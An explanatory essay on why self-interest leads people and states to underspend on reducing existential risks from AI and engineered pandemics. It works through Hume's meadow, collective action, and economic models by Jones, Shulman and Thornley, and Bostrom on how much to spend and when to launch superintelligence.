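# Egoism and the reluctance to bear present sacrifices for long-term technological risk

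## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

A few technologies could harm the whole human species. Nuclear weapons are the familiar case, but many people who study such dangers now worry more about engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Making such a technology safe requires sacrifices today: money for safeguards, skilled people's time, and the profit or military advantage that a company or country gives up by moving more slowly. These sacrifices lower the chance of disaster for everyone, including people who made none and people not yet born. An old argument from economics and political philosophy holds that if people look mainly to their own interest, each will leave the sacrifices to others, and they will end up with less protection than they would all have chosen if they could have bound one another to contribute.

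In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People act largely from self-interest.
2. The cost of safety falls now, on whoever pays it.
3. The benefit reaches everyone, whether they paid or not.
4. Much of the benefit comes late, or goes to people not yet born.
5. One contribution changes the risk very little.
6. So each leaves the work to others, and together they do too little.

The claim that humanity spends "too little" has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest version is that each person alive now would be better off, counting only his or her own interests, if everyone had contributed. The ambitious version is that humanity spends less than it should once the interests of future people count as well. Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are enough for the modest conclusion. Step 4 makes the underspending worse, and the ambitious conclusion depends heavily on it, but someone who cares nothing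 for future people can accept the rest of the argument without it.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, gave a recent and full version in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture at the University of Tasmania. He writes M for the effort that goes into lowering the risk, and compresses the problem into one inequality:

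MSB(M) > MPB(M)

The left side is the marginal social benefit, the value of one more unit of effort to everybody together, and the right side is the marginal private benefit, the value of that unit to the person who makes it. A self-interested person stops adding effort when the private benefit no longer covers the cost, even though the social benefit might still justify much more effort. Effort in Leigh's sense includes both building defences and holding back the dangerous capability itself, so the cost in step 2 includes forgone gains as well as money spent.

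### The undrained meadow

The classic illustration comes from *Of the origin of government*, a chapter of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume imagined two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they own in common. They can do it because each knows what the other is thinking and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners could not, because they would find it hard to agree on a plan and even harder to carry it out, since each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

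Some invented figures show what the number of owners does. Suppose that draining takes £10 of labour from each owner, that it makes each owner's share worth £30 more if all of them dig, and that every owner's digging counts equally towards the result. Where there are two owners, one who stays at home saves £10 and loses £15, so he digs. Where there are a thousand, he saves £10 and loses three pence. If all thousand reason this way nobody digs, and each is £20 worse off than he might have been. Economists call this a *collective action problem*: all would be better off if all contributed, yet each does better by not contributing. (Hume's example also contains an obstacle that has nothing to do with selfishness. A thousand perfectly generous owners would still have to agree on where the ditches go.)

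The owner who stays at home while others dig is *free riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it, like a shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that other owners pay for. People are tempted to free ride on any *public good*, meaning something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. A street lamp, for example, lights the way for anyone who walks past, and one walker leaves no less light for the next. *Public goods*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes global public goods, which benefit people across the world, from intergenerational global public goods, which also benefit people across several generations. It gives protection from existential risk as an example of the second kind.

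An *externality* is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people other than the one who decides on it, such as factory smoke that dirties the washing of households downwind. The idea is broader than free riding. A laboratory that publishes a way to make its systems safer benefits its rivals, who pay nothing for it, while one that releases a dangerous system exposes strangers to harm without giving them a say. Self-interest leads to too little safety in the first case and too much danger in the second, and the same firm may well do both.

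An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, for example from an engineered virus, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a lasting dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. The difference matters to a selfish person because a pandemic that kills everybody ten years from now would kill her too, while a dystopia that begins in two centuries would not affect her.

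Economists usually measure how much safety is worth to such a person using the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the value is $10 million, which is about what US agencies use. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves, not what any particular person's life is worth, so it fits an argument about self-interest fairly well.

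How closely existential risk resembles the meadow is open to dispute. *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a short forum post, likens it to the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by grazing one more animal. A reader replied that a herder who restrains himself when his neighbours don't usually ends up worse off, even if his stewardship works, whereas someone who puts a disproportionate effort into preventing a catastrophe, and succeeds, is still far better off because he is alive. The reply is right as far as it goes, but it assumes that the effort succeeds. An ordinary citizen's contribution has only a minute chance of deciding the matter, so step 5 holds for her. It may not hold for a large state or one of a handful of companies leading a technology, and then bearing the burden alone can be the selfish choice.

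### How selfish people have to be

Philosophers use "egoism" for three claims that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Egoism" (2002) defines *psychological egoism* as the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. *Rational egoism* is the claim that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. *Ethical egoism* is the same claim about what I morally ought to do.

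Step 1 is a prediction about behaviour, so it doesn't depend on the two claims about what people ought to do. Someone can think free riding is both wrong and foolish and still expect a lot of it. That leaves psychological egoism, which would be enough to establish step 1 if it were true, but it is probably false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, few major philosophers have explicitly held it (Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham are the usual examples) and most reject it.

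The standard counter-example to psychological egoism is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. A defender of the theory can answer that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, which is true in a sense. But on that reading every deliberate act is selfish, and the theory no longer distinguishes this soldier from one who pushes somebody else onto the grenade.

Experiments also provide evidence against psychological egoism. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found that people who feel more empathy for someone in need help more, and then tested whether a hidden selfish motive explained this. Subjects helped just as much when they had an easy way to escape their own distress without helping. They also did so when their choice was secret, which removed the fear of disapproval, and when they were told that few others had volunteered, which should have relieved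 their guilt at refusing. If they had wanted to congratulate themselves, their mood should have depended on whether they had done the helping, but it depended on whether they believed the person still needed help. One objection is that the subjects may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the results very bad news for psychological egoism.

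The argument still works with a weaker premise. The philosopher Gregory Kavka used the term *predominant egoism* for the view that people act unselfishly only rarely, and then typically when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when those who benefit are friends, family or favourite causes. This view allows for the soldier and seems plausible as a description of most of us. It also leads to a weaker conclusion. Some people will adopt the survival of humanity as a favourite cause and give money or a career to it, so we should expect some protection, but too little.

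The premise can also be too weak to support step 6. *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* assumes only that people value their own safety above that of a randomly chosen stranger. Suppose I count a stranger's interests at one millionth of my own. The interests of eight billion strangers then count for eight thousand times as much as mine, so by my own preferences I should readily make sacrifices for their safety. Step 6 therefore also requires that my concern not grow in proportion to the number of strangers. This is very likely true of most people, since nobody is eight thousand times as moved by eight thousand deaths as by one, but it is a further psychological claim on which the argument depends.

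When the parties are states, the argument does not require even predominant egoism. A government whose officials work solely for the good of its own citizens still has reason to hope that other governments will pay for safer laboratories and better disease surveillance. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) raised this issue in *Existential AI risk*, when discussing Charles Jones's estimate of what society should spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. Jones does not specify who would do the spending. Chevalier suggested that a natural way to extend his model is to let each national government spend on behalf of its own people. The question of free riding then returns, even if no individual is selfish.

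### Other people, later selves and later generations

Complaints about "short-sighted selfishness" run together three different gaps.

One gap is between me and other people alive now. The owners of the meadow could dig this week and have better grass by summer, but nobody digs, for reasons that have nothing to do with time.

A person may also put his present self ahead of his future self. A man alone on an island has nobody to free ride on, but he may still put off mending his roof until the rain comes in. Hume thought no quality in human nature caused more fatal errors than this preference for what is near. He asked why there is disorder when everybody has a great interest in an orderly society and can see that they do. His answer was that whatever is near, in space or in time, strikes the imagination more vividly than what is remote, and moves us more even when we know it is worth less.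 People therefore act against their own known interest. Each also sees the others doing so, and concludes that he would be a dupe, "the cully of my integrity", if he alone held back.

Impatience of this kind differs from egoism, and rational egoism forbids it. Rational egoism holds that when a good arrives does not matter in itself, so I ought to give up a small gain today for a larger one in thirty years. Derek Parfit used this requirement to challenge the egoist. Suppose I have no desire now for a good pension, though I know I will want one later. The rational egoist says I must contribute anyway. But if I may ask why I should make sacrifices for other people, I may equally ask why I should make them for my future self. The distinction matters for the argument about technological risk because evidence that people neglect their own later years is evidence of impatience and does not by itself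 show that they are selfish.

The gap between this generation and later ones would remain even if everyone alive cooperated perfectly and planned with perfect patience for the rest of their lives. As Leigh put it in the Australian Treasury lecture, future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate us for protecting them. How much this matters depends on how much protection the living would fund for their own sake, since whatever saves them from extinction also saves their descendants. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, claims that a policy based on standard cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on strong *longtermism*. (Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.) If that is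 correct, most of the shortfall in protection comes from how living people deal with one another and with their own futures, and comparatively little comes from indifference to the unborn.

Each gap needs its own remedy. A tax can make the thousand owners pay for their ditches, and a pension scheme that locks money away can protect a man from his own impatience, but neither gives the unborn a say. Hume's remedy was government. He noticed that we resolve to prefer the greater good when an action is a year away, and waver only as it approaches. People will therefore consent in advance to magistrates whose immediate interest lies in enforcing the rules, and he wrote that this is how societies build bridges, open harbours and fit out fleets. Government addresses both impatience and free riding, but only within a state. No magistrate governs the states themselves, and Hume's magistrates have an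 interest only in their existing subjects, which leaves out the unborn.

### From Hume to existential risk

The argument took its modern form in Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson, an economist, argued that large groups of people with a common interest generally will not band together to pursue it, because a rational member gains by letting the others do the work. Many social scientists had assumed that they would. The economist Robert Heilbroner raised the question of later generations separately in 1975, amid alarm about population and resources. He took up the old question of what posterity has ever done for us, and the worry behind it that self-interest gives no reason to make sacrifices for people who can never do anything for us in return.

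In his original article on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called reductions in such risks global public goods, which the market may therefore undersupply. *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* quotes this passage. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom added that even a single world state would capture only a small fraction of the benefit, since most of it would go to people who do not yet exist. Ord likewise holds that protecting humanity from existential risk involves the difficulties of both global coordination and policy across generations.

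By then, some people who had no general objection to markets had also accepted the argument. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* is by a Chicago-trained economist and textbook writer who describes himself as a lover of markets but has come to think they are probably steering humanity towards an AI system that nobody can control. Leigh's lecture gives a reason to think that new technologies are a harder case than Hume's meadow, which nobody in the *Treatise* makes a living by flooding. Developers of advanced AI or biotechnology earn profits or strategic advantage from the capabilities that create the danger, while much of the return on defensive work goes to their rivals and to later generations. Leigh calls this an innovation externality and lists it separately from free riding by states and the unborn's lack of a say.

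## What avoiding a catastrophe is worth to a purely selfish person

People might neglect a danger because removing it isn't worth the money to them, in which case their neglect isn't free riding. The argument therefore depends on how much safety is worth to a person who cares nothing about anyone else, including later generations. The value of a statistical life gives a rough estimate. If that value is $10 million, she would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of dying, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000).

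The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used this reasoning to estimate what society should spend on making AI safer. He begins with a comparison to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3% and led Americans to cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the danger from advanced AI is at least that large, so spending on a similar scale might be worthwhile.

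Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. A 2020 model he built with two colleagues implied that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Chevalier pointed out a difference that matters more here, which is that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Americans' sacrifices during Covid-19 are therefore evidence of what people will give up for protection they can largely keep to themselves, which they can't do with safer AI.

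### Jones's spending rule

The model has a single agent with income y, who consumes c and spends x on safety. At the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the main case, there is a one-off risk of extinction, δ(x), and the risk falls as x rises. If the agent survives, the rest of life is worth V. The agent chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u is the satisfaction that consumption brings and β is a discount for delay. V contains the agent's own future consumption and nothing else, which is what makes the agent selfish. At the best level of x, the last dollar costs exactly as much in lost consumption as it brings in a better chance of living to enjoy V. Jones rearranges this condition into a rule for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

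s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of risk with respect to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life relative to yearly consumption)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. At 0.01, 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He assumes the risk is 1% over the next two decades. American consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. A risk ten times smaller would give the same answer if the elasticity were ten times larger.

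The full model replaces the guessed elasticity with a curve that allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case spending can never remove more than half of the 1% risk, and devoting one whole year's GDP to safety would eliminate half of that half. In other words, as Jones put it in slides of August 2025, a year's GDP takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That sounds like a terrible return, but the model still recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

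| Case | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Jones kept the headline figures when the paper became a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In an article for Stanford's business school, Dave Gilson (2026) converts 1% of GDP to more than $310 billion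 a year.

### When the right amount is nothing

A selfish agent should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys too little safety. In Jones's approximation this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP (willingness to pay) is what removing all of the removable risk would be worth, in years of income. In the baseline case ξ is one half and T is ten. Half of a 1% risk is removable, and the life remaining after ten years is worth about 120 years of consumption, so WTP is 0.6. The product is 3, and spending pays. It would drop below 1 if the risk were only 0.1%, or if money were five times less effective.

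The T in this condition is hard to justify, and a good deal depends on it. On the baseline assumptions, eliminating the whole risk is worth 0.6 of a year's income, and spending one year's income eliminates half of it. So the agent pays a full year's income for something worth 0.3 of one, and continuing to pay for ten years doesn't make it better value. In the full solution, the agent spends 15.8% of income for ten years, or almost 1.6 years' income, to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, which is less than five months' income. Anybody who trades money against risk at the rate Jones assumes would refuse. The working paper of March 2025 appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in decades of income, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should.

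Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The baseline recommendation falls to zero, while 8.3% becomes the recommendation for a risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Those two risks are the median answers, depending on how the question was worded, in the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. His large figures therefore hold if one accepts those estimates and expects the whole danger to fall within a decade, but they don't follow from a risk of 1%. The 1.8% figure also holds, but as a total for the whole period, which is about $1,000 per person, or $100 a year for ten years.

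Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. Spending that much every year for a decade would cost each American about $3,000. It would be worth the cost if it lowered each person's risk of dying by at least 0.03 percentage points.

### A programme with a price

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* starts from a list of things the US government could buy. It considers events that would kill at least five billion people, and combines Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives an American alive today roughly a 1% chance of dying in such an event, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

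Their programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, or about $1,200 per American. Their itemised total is $319.6 billion, of which more than nine-tenths is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI.

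Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme would save 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to future generations.

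The assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them.

Even if they are right, the government should not necessarily spend the full $400 billion. A benefit of $517 billion shows that the programme is worth its cost on average. Suppose the most effective $200 billion of spending brings $400 billion of the benefit and the remaining $200 billion brings only $117 billion. Then a selfish taxpayer should want the first $200 billion and refuse the second. Shulman and Thornley themselves observe that such measures often make one another less useful, because safer research leaves less for an early-warning network to do.

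The natural reply is that they chose nearly every number to be unfavourable to their own case. Their best guess for the cut in risk is 0.5 percentage points, not 0.1. With that guess, the department's main figure of $11.8 million for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost, so most parts of the programme could be well below average and still be worth their cost. The pandemic measures can also be justified separately. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. I find this reply convincing for the pandemic spending, because past pandemics provide evidence for the estimates, but for AI it only replaces one guess with a more generous one.

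The case is also weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people to protect, and its government puts a much lower value on a life, so on the cautious figures the same programme would cost far more than it was worth if Britain paid for it alone. Countries could share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

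### Adding a little altruism

Very few people are as selfish as Jones's agent, and small departures from selfishness make a large difference. The last row of the table adds one future generation, equal in size to the present population. Jones values each future person's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since future people would have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples what is at stake and raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

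In a later extension of his model, the agent instead divides income between consumption, aid that saves lives abroad, and AI safety. Rich countries' spending on such aid gives some indication of how much their citizens will give up to save a stranger. Reducing an extinction risk has a small probability of saving some eight billion strangers, and the extension values their lives at the same rate. This raises the simple estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

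The extension is presented as a matter of consistency and seems fair on those terms, but it's less convincing as a description of what people want. It assumes that someone who will pay a little to save a few strangers will pay proportionally more to save billions, whereas step 6 of the argument requires that most people's concern doesn't grow this way.

### How much weight the inputs can bear

The estimates of the risk are the most obvious weakness. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, notes that question framing and other biases may affect expert surveys. He quotes a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic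 objection that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without analyzing its incentives to help or harm them.

In other models, too, a small risk can justify a large payment. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), calculated that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even if that risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. But this assumes that the payment would eliminate the risk, which no available measure does.

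It is harder to say whether money reduces the risk, and the two main estimates are far apart. Per dollar, Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers an American's risk of dying about fifteen times as much as spending does in Jones's baseline. This is why they can recommend their programme at a level of risk where optimal spending in Jones's model, with the units corrected, is zero. Both estimates may be right if a few cheap measures provide most of the benefit and most of a year's GDP spent on safety would be wasted. But neither is based on evidence about what safety research has achieved. Lashkari's slides mark Jones's 0.01 with two question marks. He also doubted that spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. If safety means slower progress, the delay in receiving AI's benefits must be counted against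 it, a trade-off that Jones had studied in an earlier paper.

The value of a statistical life is a more reliable measure, provided that the payments stay small. Agencies derive it from choices about risks of around one in 10,000, such as the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. It soon gives absurd results when applied to large risks. Removing a 10% chance of death would be worth $1 million, which most people don't have, and losing each further dollar matters more as a person gets poorer. Jones's model accounts for this effect. Shulman and Thornley hardly need to, because the payment they propose is only about $1,200 for a risk reduction of roughly one in 2,000.

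Chevalier doubted that the figure applies to extinction, and tested it against spending on asteroid defence. NASA showed in 2022 that it could deflect an asteroid. She estimated, very roughly, that a $3 billion programme had lowered the chance of an impact devastating the United States by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. If that spending reflects what Americans think their lives are worth, they value each life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. Yet the public likes asteroid defence, and only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't do it.

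One explanation Chevalier considered for the low spending on safety is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. A selfish person can't have this reason, because she loses her own life either way and doesn't care what happens to everybody else. The other explanations, that people have trouble judging very small probabilities and that countries hope others will pay, seem more likely to me. If either is right, the low spending shows that people fail to buy safety, but not how much they would gain from it.

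### One agent deciding for everybody

All these calculations unrealistically assume that when one person gives up money to reduce the risk, everyone else gives up the same amount. In Jones's equations, the risk depends on total spending, and a single agent chooses how much each person spends. If the agent chooses $1,000, some 340 million Americans spend $340 billion between them, and each benefits from the safety that the whole sum buys.

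No actual person has that choice, because each person, like each of Hume's thousand owners, decides only about her own share. Shulman and Thornley accept that few people have a selfish reason to work for a safer world. The sums in this section are what selfish people would want a government to collect from everyone, including themselves, and not a prediction of what any of them would give voluntarily.

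## When self-interest favours accepting the risk

A person who opposes slowing down a dangerous technology may be free riding, hoping that others will make the sacrifices that caution requires. But she may instead expect the delay to leave her worse off even if everyone else accepts it too. This is a serious possibility with advanced AI, which might bring great wealth and much longer lives to people who are alive when it arrives. About 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, each day it is delayed to make it safer would mean the deaths of many people alive today whom it could have saved.

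### Wealth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked when people should carry on with rapid progress in AI and when they should stop. In the working paper that preceded the article, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that adopting advanced AI would raise the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year, at the price of a one-off risk that everybody dies. People should adopt it if

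(1 − risk) × (welfare with AI) > welfare without AI

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Economists express this as a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value to her of one more dollar. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. Jones also considers an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite at once, and a case in which it halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year. The highest acceptable risks are as follows.

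| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is close to 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for faster growth, and almost any risk for infinite consumption. Jones finds the second result unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses higher values of γ.

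At higher values of γ, even infinite wealth is worth little risk. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. With that valuation and a γ of 2, no amount of consumption can bring anyone more than seven units of satisfaction, and the average American already has six. She would accept at most a one in seven chance of dying to get the last unit. Since ordinary growth would eventually bring her much of that unit anyway, the acceptable risk falls to half that, 7.1%. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model is similarly cautious.

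This ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer life. A lower chance of dying from disease and a higher chance of dying from AI are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". By his formula, halving mortality with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26% when γ is 2, so longer life accounts for most of the 29% in the table.

The answer also depends on the size of the danger. In a simpler model in the same working paper, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up both figures. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years and a 4% risk. But if the danger is 2% a year, they should never start, even if γ is 1.

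His planner is not an egoist, since it counts people born later. But the formula depends only on the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate, so the table applies equally to one selfish person who discounts her own future by 1% a year.

### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026) goes further in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field, and Bostrom did much to make its dangers a subject of study. Here he adopts the *existing-people view*, also called a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during surgery, but refusing it is also dangerous.

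Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit ours, would let everybody stay as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year, and if the rate never rose they would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

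(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% is a break-even point, not a recommendation, because waiting for a safer launch may be better than either option. The figure also depends on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same inequality would give a limit of 33%.

### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets people postpone the launch while safety work reduces the danger. Suppose the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by one percentage point. But in his model 2.5% of people die each year, and nine in ten of them would have survived the launch, so the wait costs 2.25 points and it is better to go ahead. If the risk is 50%, a year's wait gains five points and costs only 1.25. In general, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

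(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after it, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With progress of 10% a year, this comes to about 19%.

The table shows how the best waiting time changes as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds assumptions, with safety progress fixed at 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The second column, derived from the paper's formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative were never to launch.

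| Assumption | Limit if the alternative is never | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value as life lengthens | 61% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

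Discounting has the largest effect on the second column because most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Even in that row, people who start with a risk of 50% should launch once it falls to about 21%.

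The pace of safety work matters as much as the starting risk. If safety work halves the danger every year, no starting risk in the first two rows justifies waiting more than five years. If it doesn't reduce the danger at all, waiting has no benefit, and the choice is again between accepting the risk now and never accepting it.

These waiting times are probably too short. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right life expectancy, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that death rate, the launching point in his formula falls from a risk of 19% to about 6%, and a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting about ten years instead of eight months. The correction is smaller in the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life, where the launching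 point drops from 25% to about 16%, because much of the reason not to wait there is impatience for the better life. The limit of 97% doesn't change, since it depends only on life expectancy.

Other calculations of this kind have also proved fragile. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* gave Jones's planner the option to pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

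### Fast development and then a pause

Bostrom recommends developing superintelligence quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety work will go much faster once researchers can study the finished system and get help from it. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months after the system exists, then by 25% over the following year, which together remove almost half the risk. After that, it falls by 5% or 10% a year, and eventually by 2%.

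Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work lowers it by 5% a year until the system exists. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause after arrival is about nine months. If people can speed up development, the best plan is to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

The recommendation to hurry depends almost entirely on the assumed burst of progress, in which researchers learn faster from the finished system than from its predecessors. Without that burst, there would be no special reason to finish the system early. The recommendation also assumes that a system too dangerous to release is safe to study, and that its developer can hold it back while competitors catch up.

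Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. It also treats the launch date as something a single person could set. In practice, a badly designed pause might push development into secret or military projects, add paperwork without improving safety, or become a permanent ban. He accepts that calls for a pause could do some good even if they fail, for example by attracting money to safety research.

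### One person and everyone alive

The existing-people view adds up the interests of some eight billion people, whereas an egoist considers only her own. Egoists of different ages and states of health would choose very different launch dates. If safety improves by 10% a year, the formula implies that someone with ten years left should favour a launch at a risk of 48%. At the same rate of progress, a year's wait would lower a 5% risk from AI by half a percentage point, while a healthy 20-year-old has only a 0.07% chance of dying in that year. To maximise her length of life, she should wait, even though launching at once is optimal in the model for the average person.

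Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable. He argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. In Jones's model, poorer people should also accept more danger, because they gain more from extra consumption.

A pause is thus an unusual public good, because everybody gets it but a dying man may be worse off for it even if it costs him no money. If he opposes it, he isn't free-riding on others' efforts to secure it, because he doesn't want them to succeed. If he also controls the launch, he can impose his preferred risk on everyone younger. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors should accept even more. Spreading safety techniques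 might therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because a somewhat safer system could be just safe enough for such an actor to launch.

### Who gets the extra years

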